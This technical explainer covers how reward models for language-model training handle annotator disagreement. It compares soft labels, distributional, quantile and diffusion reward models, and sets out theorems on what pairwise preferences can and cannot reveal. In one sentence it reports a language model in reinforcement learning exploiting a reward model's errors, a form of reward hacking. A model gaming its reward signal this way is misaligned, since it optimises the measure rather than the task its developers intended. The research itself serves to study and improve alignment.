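The theorems assume unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score. Under those assumptions, two responses that split annotators evenly should usually get similar scores. In practice, a reward model has to score new responses to new instructions, and it may not be able to detect from the text that people would disagree.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from the language model Llama 3 8B. They trained some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's label, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. For each pair, they calculated the predicted probability that an annotator would choose the response with the higher score. The minimum is 50%, which means the two responses have equal scores.

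Zhang and colleagues found that reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators' preferences diverged as when they agreed, even after training on every label. On pairs where annotators agreed, the models' average preference for one response was 79% for MultiPref and 75% for HelpSteer2 when trained on majority labels, and 67% and 72% when trained on all labels. Zhang and colleagues also trained a regression model to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, and it was slightly less decisive. With aggregated labels, its predicted ratings differed by 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.34 on the most divided pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

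Two large public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, showed the same pattern. On MultiPref, Skywork's average was 84% for pairs on which annotators agreed and still 76% for pairs that most annotators considered tied. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Small gaps would not have helped developers find divided pairs with the Bradley-Terry models that Zhang and colleagues tested. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair without such a division. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and guessing would give 0.5.

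The theorems describe a different failure, in which the Borda count can put the wrong response first even when the reward model predicts every split correctly. The experiments show that the predicted splits are often wrong as well. For the Cambridge example and others like it, a reward model may favour the English guide as strongly as if nobody had taken the instruction to mean Cambridge, Massachusetts.

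### Softer labels and smaller gaps

An obvious repair is to train on the proportion of annotators who chose each response, known as a soft label, instead of the majority's choice. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the general case for this in machine learning: when annotators systematically disagree, the distribution of their labels is a better target than any single vote. If a proportion c of annotators chose A over B, the loss is

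−c log logistic(r_A − r_B) − (1 − c) log logistic(r_B − r_A).

For a single pair considered alone, a 60–40 split in the labels gives a score gap of about 0.41, while unanimous labels increase the gap indefinitely unless something else limits it.

Treating each annotator's label as a separate example and averaging gives this same loss. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on all labels were therefore in effect trained on soft labels, yet they still scored diverging pairs decisively. On MultiPref, the extra labels also made the models less confident about pairs that annotators agreed on.

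*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* more recently compared soft and majority labels for Bradley-Terry models. Soft labels produced smaller gaps but had mixed effects on accuracy. With Llama 3.2 3B trained on MultiPref, they lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 71.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and raised it from 57.1% to 59.3% on PPE-P, a set of human preferences. They also made the predicted probabilities more accurate on PPE-P. In reinforcement learning, the reward model with majority labels deteriorated quickly as the language model learned to exploit its errors. The paper does not report this problem for the reward model with soft labels. So there are practical reasons to use soft labels even if they don't reveal different readings.

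Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried a cheaper method for datasets with only one label per pair. They asked Llama 3 70B to judge each pair ten times and used the results to set a margin m, from 0 for a 5–5 split to 1 for a unanimous verdict. The training loss becomes

−log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected − m),

so a pair with a unanimous verdict needs a gap that is larger by 1 to reach the same loss as an evenly split pair.

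The method was tested on 150 pairs of responses. For each pair, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. For instructions with several correct answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For instructions with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The improvement is small for a test of this size, and the correlation fell slightly on two of the six datasets.

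Ten judgments from one language model are also a poor substitute for judgments from ten people. If Llama always took "Cambridge" to mean the English city, all ten of its judgments would favour A over B. The margin would be 1, and training would widen the gap between the two guides' scores when it ought to narrow it.

Softer training can also make models less confident where annotators agree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, found that soft labels brought predictions closer to annotators' views on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models marked more comments as contested than the annotators had, and did not reliably identify the ones that were. Classifying comments is a different task from scoring responses, but the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on all of MultiPref's labels showed a similar loss of confidence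 on pairs where annotators agreed.

Even perfect soft labels would not change the order of the responses in the Cambridge example. The theorem already assumes that the reward model learns from the exact proportion of people who choose each response, and A still comes first, so best-of-N sampling would still return it.

A small gap can also mean different things. *ResponseRank* treats agreement among annotators as a sign of preference strength, but warns that such signals are noisy. On that view, a 60–40 split means a slight preference, although every annotator may have felt strongly about the choice. In an example from Padmakumar and colleagues about which season is best, their method lowers the predicted probability of choosing "Fall" over "Summer" from 85% to 62%, and of choosing "Fall" over "Autumn" from 68% to 52%. People disagree about whether fall is better than summer, whereas "Fall"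 and "Autumn" are the same answer.

If annotators were evenly split between the two cities, A and B would get equal scores, and so would two equally good guides to the English city. It makes no difference which of the two English guides the system returns, but whether it returns A or B, half the people who asked will get a guide to the wrong city.

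## Predicting a spread of scores for each response

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that a standard reward model can represent disagreement only by narrowing the gap between two scores. A distributional reward model instead predicts a distribution of scores for each response. The distribution should be narrow when people would value the response similarly, as with C in the Cambridge example, and wide when they would not, as with A and B.

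Models that predict a spread of scores detect disagreement better than standard reward models, though only modestly well in published tests. They also predict the spread for each response separately, so they don't show how the readings link the scores of different responses.

### A mean and a width, or ten fixed values

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two forms of this idea, which they called distributional preference learning. Both start from a language model (Llama 2 7B in their experiments) and replace the usual single output with several.

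The mean-and-variance form has two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It assumes that people's scores for a response follow a normal distribution and that scores for different responses are independent. This gives

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If an annotator chose A, the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Wider distributions bring the prediction closer to 50%. With a gap of 1 between the means, A wins 92% of the time if both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2.

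The categorical form makes no assumption about the shape. It has ten outputs, which give the probabilities of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. To predict a choice, the model goes through every combination of a score for A and a score for B, multiplies their probabilities, and adds up the combinations in which A's score is higher, plus half of those in which the scores are equal:

loss = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | A) p(uⱼ | B) × (1 if uᵢ > uⱼ, ½ if uᵢ = uⱼ, 0 if uᵢ < uⱼ).

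Siththaranjan and colleagues added a small bonus for spread-out probabilities, because it made training more stable.

The form of the distribution matters in the Cambridge example, where A's true mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.49. Given the true means and standard deviations of all three responses, the normal formula predicts that A beats B 61% of the time, close to the real 60%. But it predicts that A beats C only 42% of the time, when the real figure is also 60%. A's value is always 0 or 1, whereas a normal curve puts much of its probability in between. Under normal curves, the more frequent winner always has the higher mean, so the model has to give A a higher mean than C to predict that A usually wins. Ranking the responses by these means would give A, C, B, the same order as the Borda count.

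The categorical form can represent the example exactly. It can put 60% of A's probability on 1 and 40% on 0, do the reverse for B, and put all of C's on a value near 0.7. All three predicted win rates are then 60%, and C has the highest mean. But any of the eight values between 0 and 1 for C would fit the choices equally well, so this form can recover the right order but isn't guaranteed to.

The widths are meant to reflect hidden context, not a lack of training data, so a response that divides people should keep a wide distribution even with unlimited data. A narrow distribution is not evidence that the model was trained on enough similar responses to be trusted. Because hidden context includes lapses of attention, careless annotators can widen a distribution, as can different readings of the instruction.

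### Measuring hidden context across a dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with a version of r², the statistic that describes how much variation a regression explains. Each response has a predicted mean and a predicted variance, and

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the variances).

An r² of 1 means that all variation in scores comes from differences between responses. The lower r² is, the more of the variation comes from hidden context. For the Cambridge responses, the variance of the means is 0.016 and the average variance is 0.16, so r² is about 0.09. If the reward model received the annotator's city as an input, r² would be 1.

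They tested the measure on the HH-RLHF dataset.

| Criterion behind the labels | r², mean-and-variance form | r², categorical form |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both forms had their lowest r² on the mixed data, where the criterion is a hidden context. But the mean-and-variance form had an r² of 0.53 on the mixed data, the same as the categorical form had on the harmlessness data alone. A developer with a single r² from one dataset therefore could not conclude much from it. The measure is more useful for comparing datasets under the same form.

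The experiment also relied on altered data. Most of the original harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so the reward models could infer the criterion from the prompt. To hide the criterion, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. This makes the test more like the Cambridge case, where nothing in the instruction indicates which city an annotator had in mind. But the labels now follow two competing criteria across the entire dataset. In ordinary preference data only some instructions are ambiguous, and each in its own way, so the effect on r² would probably be much smaller.

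The predicted variance can show which responses are risky. In the simulation described earlier, the models predicted wide distributions for the gambles and narrow ones for the safe options. In the real data, one prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the article a higher mean score than a refusal, but also a higher variance, so a cautious selection rule could avoid it.

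### Learning from ties and strong preferences

The original loss uses only the winner of each comparison. Zhang and colleagues also used ties and the strength of each preference, which say more about width. In their mean-and-variance model, an annotator's label depends on the difference between the two scores, r_A − r_B. This difference is normally distributed with

mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

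The formula printed in the paper divides the mean by the square root of the variance, which is apparently a typesetting error. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and a larger one is a strong preference for A. Negative differences of the same sizes are slight and strong preferences for B. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to minimize the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities of the five labels and the labels that annotators gave.

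The benefit is clearest when two responses have the same mean. Under the original loss, every such pair is simply a 50–50 choice. With five labels, the predictions depend on the standard deviation of the difference:

| Standard deviation | Strongly B | Slightly B | Tie | Slightly A | Strongly A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

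A pair that nearly everyone finds equal now looks different from one on which people hold strong and opposite views. The fixed cut points also set the scale of the scores. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that without them, doubling every mean and standard deviation would leave all predicted choices unchanged.

The correlation ρ accounts for a person's tendency to give similar responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant chosen from 0, 0.5 and 1. They used ρ only in training, since a new pair has no labels to calculate it from.

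They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings. It predicts the share of annotators who would give each rating, again with a KL loss, and ranks responses by their expected rating. They measured divisiveness by multiplying the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. The product is highest, at 0.25, when half the annotators would give each of these ratings. If the 60% who think of England gave response A a 5 and the others gave it a 1, the product would be 0.24. But if the two groups gave it a 4 and a 2, the product would be zero, even though they would be just as divided about what the instruction meant.

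### Finding the pairs that divide annotators

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these models could pick out pairs on which annotators had strong and opposite preferences. Such pairs make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. The mean-and-variance model calculates

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

for each pair, and a low value counts as a sign of division. The researchers tuned the weight λ on 500 separate examples. For standard reward models, they used the score gap alone.

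The table reports AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a divided pair above one that isn't divided. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. AUROC covers every possible threshold for calling a pair divided, so it doesn't require choosing one. The table also gives accuracy, which is how often a model prefers the same response as the annotator. All the models started from Llama 3 8B.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
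|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-and-variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, five labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Only the distributional models detected division better than guessing would. With the five-label loss, the mean-and-variance model did so while matching the accuracy of the Bradley-Terry models. With the original loss, accuracy on MultiPref was only 53.3%, where a coin flip would get about 50%.

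An AUROC of 0.648 is still low for practical use. If the classifier's values for divided and other pairs followed two normal curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the divided pairs in HelpSteer2 would also flag about 30% of the others. Because divided pairs are uncommon, only about 23% of the flagged pairs would be divided, compared with 15% of pairs picked at random. For the mean-and-variance model on MultiPref, the corresponding figures would be 15% and 11%.

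The test sets were also small. Each had 500 pairs, and if the shares of divided pairs match those of the full datasets, about 55 pairs in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2 were divided. The margin of error on each AUROC is then about ±0.07 or ±0.08. The gap between 0.573 and 0.582 is much smaller than that, so the HelpSteer2 results are not good evidence that the five-label loss detects division better than the original one.

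Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a standard model, had the lowest AUROC on MultiPref, 0.400, because its score gaps tended to be larger on divided pairs. If a large gap had counted as the sign of division, its AUROC would have been 0.600, almost as high as the 0.615 of the mean-and-variance model, which was trained for the purpose. Nobody would have chosen that rule in advance, but the mean-and-variance model had the advantage of a weight tuned on labelled examples.

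Zhang and colleagues found that underspecification contributes to only about a fifth of diverging pairs, while differences over length and format contribute to many more. Even detecting every diverging pair would therefore not be the same as detecting ambiguous instructions.

### Predicting quantiles

A model can also describe a distribution by its quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings fall. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains a reward model to predict evenly spaced quantiles. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 when a prediction is one point too low and 0.1 when it is one point too high, so the value that 90% of ratings fall below minimises the average loss. For response A in the Cambridge example, the quantiles would be 0 up to the 40% mark and 1 above it, so this method can represent two separate peaks.

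Dorka's model predicts quantiles for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A second small network weights the attributes based on the instruction. Training the quantile predictions requires ratings of individual responses, since comparisons alone provide no values to take quantiles of. On RewardBench, the model scored 91.2, against 90.8 for ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts one number for each attribute, and 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model. All three were based on Llama 3 8B. RewardBench tests only which response a model ranks higher, so the result provides little evidence about whether the predicted distributions are right.

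The way the model combines attributes can also remove disagreement between them. The formula takes a weighted average of the attributes' quantiles, although Dorka describes the result as a mixture of their distributions. Suppose a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and both have equal weight. A mixture would have one peak at 0 and another at 1. Averaging the quantiles gives a single peak at 0.5, a score the response has on neither attribute.

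### A diffusion reward model

*Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September 2026, takes its method from image generators. Wang, He and colleagues object that each of the earlier designs restricts the distributions a model can predict. A normal curve has one peak, a categorical distribution is only as fine as its steps, and predicted quantiles can come out in the wrong order. Their model generates individual scores that together form the distribution, rather than predicting a description of it.

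The first component is an encoder, an existing reward model with 7.5 billion parameters and its scoring head removed. It turns the instruction and response into a list of numbers that represents them, and its weights stay frozen throughout. The second component is a new head with only about 12 million parameters, which learns to remove noise from scores. During training, the program takes a known score from the data and mixes it with random noise:

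noisy score = √ᾱ × score + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise.

ᾱ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over 1,000 noise levels. The head predicts the noise from the noisy score, the noise level and the encoder's output, and the loss is the squared error of this prediction.

To score a new response, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. By default it does this 32 times from different random starting points, producing 32 scores. If similar responses in the training data received both high and low scores, some runs should end near the high scores and others near the low ones. Averaging the 32 scores gives a single number for ordinary uses such as best-of-N sampling.

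Wang, He and colleagues trained one version on 569,000 examples with ratings for up to 19 attributes. Each example supplies one target number per rated attribute, so the model has to infer disagreement from similar responses with different numbers. They trained another version on 273,000 comparisons. Comparisons contain no scores, so the researchers made up scores of 0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one, and added a Bradley-Terry loss.

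The spread of those invented scores is a poor measure of how much people disagree about a response. In the Cambridge example, A wins 60% of its comparisons, so its invented score would be 0.5 in 60% of cases and −0.5 in the rest. C wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 40% of those with A, or half overall. Its invented scores would therefore be spread slightly more widely than A's, even though C is worth 0.7 to everyone. The spread depends on which responses C was compared with.

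The extra component adds little time. Scoring a response takes 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for the encoder with its original head, and the 32 runs take barely longer than one because they happen in parallel. Averaged over six test scores from five benchmarks, the ratings-trained version reached 66.2, against 62.3 for ArmoRM, which learned from the same data. More than half of that advantage came from one benchmark, RMB, and ArmoRM was slightly ahead on RewardBench v2. A model that predicts a distribution can clearly rank responses well, but this approach doesn't currently produce the best rankings. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a standard reward model trained on far more data, averaged 76.9.

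### Comparing predicted scores with people's ratings

The diffusion model's 32 scores are useful for showing disagreement only if they resemble the ratings people would give. Wang, He and colleagues compared the two on the HelpSteer2 data with individual ratings, which run from 0 to 4 in their version. Their baseline was a global prior, which predicts the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every response. They measured how far each prediction was from people's ratings in three ways. The Wasserstein distance is how many points, on average, the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. The L1 distance adds up the differences in the share of each rating, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence also compares shares but uses logarithms. Lower values are better on all three.

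| Distance from people's ratings | Helpfulness: diffusion model | Helpfulness: global prior | Correctness: diffusion model | Correctness: global prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 | 0.846 | 1.019 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| L1 | 0.907 | 1.012 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

On helpfulness, the diffusion model was closer on every measure. On correctness, it was closer on Wasserstein distance, but the global prior was closer on the other two measures. This is probably because the model can distinguish good responses from bad ones, which is enough to put its scores in roughly the right part of the scale, but is worse at predicting how people's ratings divide within that part.

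A Wasserstein distance of 0.804 on a scale that spans only four points is better than it sounds, because no model could get close to zero. With three to five ratings per response, the observed ratings differ by chance from the underlying distribution of opinion. If half of all people would give the middle rating, 20% each neighbouring one and 5% each extreme, a perfect prediction would still be about 0.6 points away from three randomly chosen ratings and 0.5 from five. On this rough estimate, the diffusion model achieved about half of the possible improvement over the global prior.

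Wang, He and colleagues also checked whether the predicted scores fell into separate groups when people's ratings did. They rounded the scores to the 0–4 scale and counted a prediction as having several peaks if its scores occupied separate regions. For helpfulness, predictions had several peaks for 63% of responses that had received both low and high ratings, and for 56% of those whose ratings differed by at least two points. They also had several peaks for 38% of responses whose ratings were all within one point of each other.

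Combined with the share of responses at each level of disagreement, these figures imply that nearly half of all outputs with several peaks are false alarms, where the annotators' ratings were within one point of each other. For detecting ratings that differ by two points or more, the presence of several peaks would have an AUROC of about 0.59, in the same range as the distributional models that Zhang and colleagues tested on pairs from this dataset. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because three annotators can easily miss a real division. If 60% of people would rate a response high and 40% low, three randomly chosen annotators would all agree 28% of the time.

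The default sampling settings are another reason for caution. They work well for ranking responses, but there is no particular reason why they should also reproduce the proportions in which people disagree. At each step, the head predicts the noise both with and without the encoder's output, and the program multiplies the difference by seven. A factor of one would sample from the distribution that the head learned, while seven exaggerates the text's influence. Wang, He and colleagues chose seven because it ranked responses best, with 65.6% on RewardBench v2 against 57.6% for a factor of one. Removing the noise in more, smaller steps would normally follow the learned distribution more faithfully, but using 100 steps reduced the result to 49.4%.

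### A spread of scores is not a list of readings

Better training could make predicted distributions more accurate, but even perfect ones would not show how the scores of different responses are related. In the Cambridge example, A is good exactly when B is bad. The categorical model can give both guides their true distributions and predict every win rate correctly without representing this relationship.

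Three populations illustrate the problem. In each, 60% of people value A at 1 and the rest value it at 0, 40% value B at 1 and the rest value it at 0, and everyone values C at 0.7. The populations differ only in which people like A and which like B.

| Population | Only A is good | Only B is good | Both are good | Neither is good | A beats B | C chosen from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
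| Each person means one city | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Opinions of A and B are unrelated | 36% | 16% | 24% | 24% | 60% | 24% |
| Everyone who likes B also likes A | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

People who value A and B equally pick one at random, so A beats B 60% of the time in all three populations. A also beats C, and C beats B, 60% of the time in each. No number of pairwise comparisons could therefore tell the populations apart. The difference matters to anyone deciding what to write, because offering people both city guides would give everyone a good one in the first population, 76% of people in the second and only 60% in the third.

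Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove more generally that when the scores of three or more responses follow a joint normal distribution, infinitely many patterns of correlation produce the same choices between pairs. In the simplest case, all the means are equal, and every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. The paper also proves that asking people for the best of three responses is enough to recover the correlations, up to a choice of scale and zero point. The last column of the table shows why this can work. When people choose from all three Cambridge responses, nobody in the first population picks C, while 24% and 40% do in the other two.

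Most distributional reward models process one response at a time, so they could not store that information even if the data contained it. The diffusion model's 32 scores for A and 32 scores for B come from separate runs, and pairing them at random would often create an imaginary person who likes both guides or neither. Zhang and colleagues' model does link two responses, through ρ. For A and B, ρ should be −1, but it is a share of ties and so can't be negative. The model also discards ρ after training.

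A distribution also doesn't show why it has its peaks. A limerick that 60% of people find funny and 40% find tiresome could get the same two peaks as A, even though there is nothing to clarify with its reader. The width is a property of the response rather than the instruction, so C's narrow distribution doesn't indicate that "Cambridge" has two meanings.

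## What preference labels can reveal about the cause of disagreement

Ordinary preference labels show how often people choose each response, but very little about why they disagree. A distributional reward model learns from the same labels as a standard one, so it cannot recover the missing information. Developers can learn more by asking the same people twice and by letting them decline to choose. Even then, developers cannot tell whether annotators read the instruction differently or have different tastes unless they ask them what they thought the instruction meant.

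### Why comparisons do not determine average value

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always work out from comparisons which response has the higher average value (their Theorem 3.4). This holds even if the method gets unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses and each annotator always picks the response that is worth more to them. The theorem covers methods that never receive the hidden context, such as the annotator's reading, and that produce the same scores whenever they get the same data.

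The proof uses only two responses and two equally large groups of annotators. One response is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the other response is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In another population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Choices split 50–50 in both populations, so the method must give the same scores in both. It therefore fails to rank the responses by average value in at least one of them.

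The Cambridge example works the same way. A has an average value of 0.6, and B has an average value of 0.4. If B were worth 2 to people who mean Massachusetts, because they needed their guide more, B's average would rise to 0.8, but 60% of annotators would still choose A.

The theorem rules out a method that always works, but some methods may still work on typical data. A method can also do better if it assumes more about annotators, for example that they make more mistakes when two responses are close in value. Another option is to collect values directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on these values converges on their average, even with hidden context. Ratings are the nearest practical substitute, but they work only if a rating of 4 means roughly the same thing to every annotator.

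Pairwise comparisons can fail to show which response is the compromise. If annotators split evenly between the two cities, half would rank the Cambridge responses A, C, B and half B, C, A. Every pair would then split 50–50, as it would if half ranked them C, A, B and half B, A, C. C is everyone's second choice in the first case and A is in the second, but the comparisons are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that, among voting rules that award points for each place in a ranking, the Borda count is the only one developers can calculate from pairwise percentages. To count only first places, for example, developers would have to ask each annotator for a favourite among all the responses.

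### Three explanations for an even split

A developer may want to know whether annotators disagree because of lasting differences between them or by chance. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out which kinds of labels can answer this question. In their model, each annotator has a stable type, which covers anything lasting that affects their choices, including how they interpret the task. For a given pair of responses, the annotator prefers A (+1), prefers B (−1) or has no strict preference (0), with probabilities that depend on their type. The model doesn't assume Bradley-Terry or any other rule that turns scores into choices.

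An annotator's lean is their probability of preferring A minus their probability of preferring B. The paper defines three quantities for each pair of responses:

- μ, the average direction, is the mean lean across annotators.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of the lean across annotators.
- α is the average probability of having no strict preference.

Many interfaces force annotators to choose. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference then decide by a fair coin toss, so A wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. From anonymous forced choices, this win rate is all that anyone can learn, however many choices they collect. The same data could come from any τ and α, neither of them negative, that satisfy

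α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

When the choices split 50–50, μ is zero, and the possibilities include three very different populations:

| Population | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | People decline, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
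| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The paper proves that any test that uses only forced choices to tell two such populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. More data doesn't help, because both populations produce data with the same distribution.

In the Cambridge example, a 60% win rate for A over B means that μ is 0.2. τ could then be anything from 0 to 0.96, and α anything from 0 to 0.8. If α were 0.8, 80% of annotators would have no preference between the two city guides and the other 20% would prefer A.

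Preference labels are easier to interpret if we assume that people with no preference pick each response equally often. If they tend to pick the longer response instead, even a 60–40 split could come from a population in which nobody prefers either response.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions reveal τ. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. If a person's two answers depend only on their lean m and are otherwise independent, the product of the answers averages m² for that person and μ² + τ across everyone. For two different people, the product averages μ². Two answers differ with probability (1 − average product)/2, which gives

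disagreement between people = (1 − μ²)/2,
disagreement within a person = (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

The gap between them is exactly τ/2.

In the Cambridge example, two annotators disagree about A and B 48% of the time. If each annotator always thinks of the same city, nobody changes their answer when asked again, and τ is 0.96. If everyone instead picks a reading afresh each time, with a 60% chance of England, one person's two answers also differ 48% of the time, and τ is 0. If half the annotators have a fixed reading and half pick afresh, people change their answers 24% of the time, and τ is 0.48. Although the instruction is equally ambiguous in all three cases, a developer who relied on repeated questions would conclude that annotators were deeply divided in the first case and that the disagreement was entirely noise in the second.

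A few repeated questions are enough to tell the extremes apart. If people picked a reading afresh each time, five annotators would all repeat their first answers only about 4% of the time. Estimating τ for one pair to within about 0.2 would take roughly 100 people, each answering twice, but MultiPref has only four labels per pair. Developers could more easily estimate a dataset's average τ by repeating a sample of its questions, because the τ/2 formula also holds for averages over many pairs. They would then know how much of the disagreement is persistent, but not which instructions cause it.

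An annotator's repeated labels also have to be independent, apart from the annotator's lean toward one reading. Someone who chose a city at random on Monday and remembers the choice on Thursday will appear to have a fixed reading. Learning has the opposite effect, because an annotator who first notices the American Cambridge on seeing response B may interpret the instruction differently the next time.

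Saravanan and colleagues have no data from real annotators. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed their choice in 32% of repeated comparisons. However, they each judged answers to their own questions, so the study has no matching rate of disagreement between people, which is needed to calculate τ.

### Letting annotators decline to choose

If annotators may decline, the share who decline gives α, and the share who choose A minus the share who choose B gives μ, but these shares still don't reveal τ. Telling apart all three populations in the table above takes both declining and repeats, because declining separates only the people with no preference from the others, and repeats separate only the population with two camps.

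Saravanan and colleagues checked this with simulated annotators. They created cases with high τ, cases with high α and cases with little of either, all with the same win rates. A program had to choose one of three actions: personalise when τ was high, ask for more information or abstain when α was high, and otherwise treat disagreement as noise. With forced choices alone, it did little better than guessing. It reliably chose the right action for all three kinds of case only when the data included repeats and annotators could decline to choose. The simulated annotators matched the paper's assumptions exactly, so the test confirms the mathematics but isn't evidence about how people behave.

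The program's rule would also work badly for the Cambridge example. If annotators pick a reading afresh each time, τ and α are both zero, and the rule treats the ambiguity as noise to average out. If their readings are fixed, the rule recommends personalisation. A personalised model might learn that one user prefers guides to the English city, then give that user the wrong guide before a trip to Boston. The rule would not lead the developer to ask which city the person meant in either case.

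High α leads to a request for more information, but α combines several reasons for declining to choose. An annotator may decline because two guides to the English city are equally good, or because the choice between A and B depends on which city the writer meant. Saravanan and colleagues concede that separating such cases takes more detailed answer options or further assumptions. Because MultiPref allows ties, it gives some information about α, but a tie could have either cause.

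### What annotators should be asked

Even exact values of μ, τ and α would not show whether an instruction is ambiguous. Suppose annotators compare two limericks about a cat, and 60% always find the first funnier while 40% always find the second funnier. Then μ is 0.2, τ is 0.96 and α is 0, the same values as for A and B when each annotator has a fixed reading of the instruction. Forced choices, repeated comparisons and the option to decline would produce the same data in both cases. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that τ may reflect lasting differences in values or different interpretations of the task.

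Developers could easily ask for the missing information by having annotators write down, before they see any responses, what they think the writer wanted and whether the writer might have meant something else. The order matters because seeing A and B side by side reveals that there are two cities, and annotators who state their reading afterwards might adjust it to fit the response they liked.

Annotators could then choose the better response under the reading they gave. If they named another reading, they could choose again under that one. Those who decline to choose could say whether the responses are equally good, whether the choice depends on what the writer meant, or whether they don't know enough to judge. Asking some questions again later would show how stable the readings and choices are.

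Developers could use these answers to check how much of the disagreement the stated readings explain. In the Cambridge example, annotators who name the same city would always agree about A and B. They would agree even if they picked a city afresh each time, which would make ambiguity look like noise if developers had only their repeated choices. In the limerick example, the 60–40 split would remain among people who gave the same reading.

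The extra questions would slow annotation, and annotators may describe their readings too vaguely to compare. The questions might also prompt them to look for second meanings they would not otherwise have considered. But developers could learn whether ambiguity is a large problem in their data by asking only a sample of annotators.

### Fixing the scale with two quality bars

Preference labels also cannot fully determine the means and variances in the mean-and-variance models described earlier, also called Gaussian reward models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (May 2026) shows that adding a constant to every mean does not change any of the choices these models predict, and neither does multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. In Bradley-Terry models, only adding a constant leaves the predictions unchanged, because their formula fixes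 the amount of noise.

The paper's solution is to add labels that show whether each response clears two fixed quality bars, a low one L and a high one H. If people's scores for a response follow a normal distribution with mean μ_r and standard deviation s, the share of scores that clear a bar t is Φ((μ_r − t)/s). Let z_L and z_H be the values at which Φ equals the shares that clear L and H. Then

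s = (H − L) / (z_L − z_H) and μ_r = L + s × z_L.

For example, the bars could be at 0 and 1. If 69% of scores are above the low bar and 31% are above the high one, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1. If the shares are 98% and 2%, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is only 0.24.

This works only if scores are roughly normally distributed. In the Cambridge example, response A has a score of 1 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. With thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75, 60% of scores are above both, so z_L equals z_H and the formula divides by zero. A model trained on such labels could only predict an extremely wide curve.

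Developers also may not need a fixed scale. Multiplying every standard deviation by the same number doesn't change their order, so the most divisive response stays the most divisive. Cautious selection rules, which subtract some multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, also still pick the same response.

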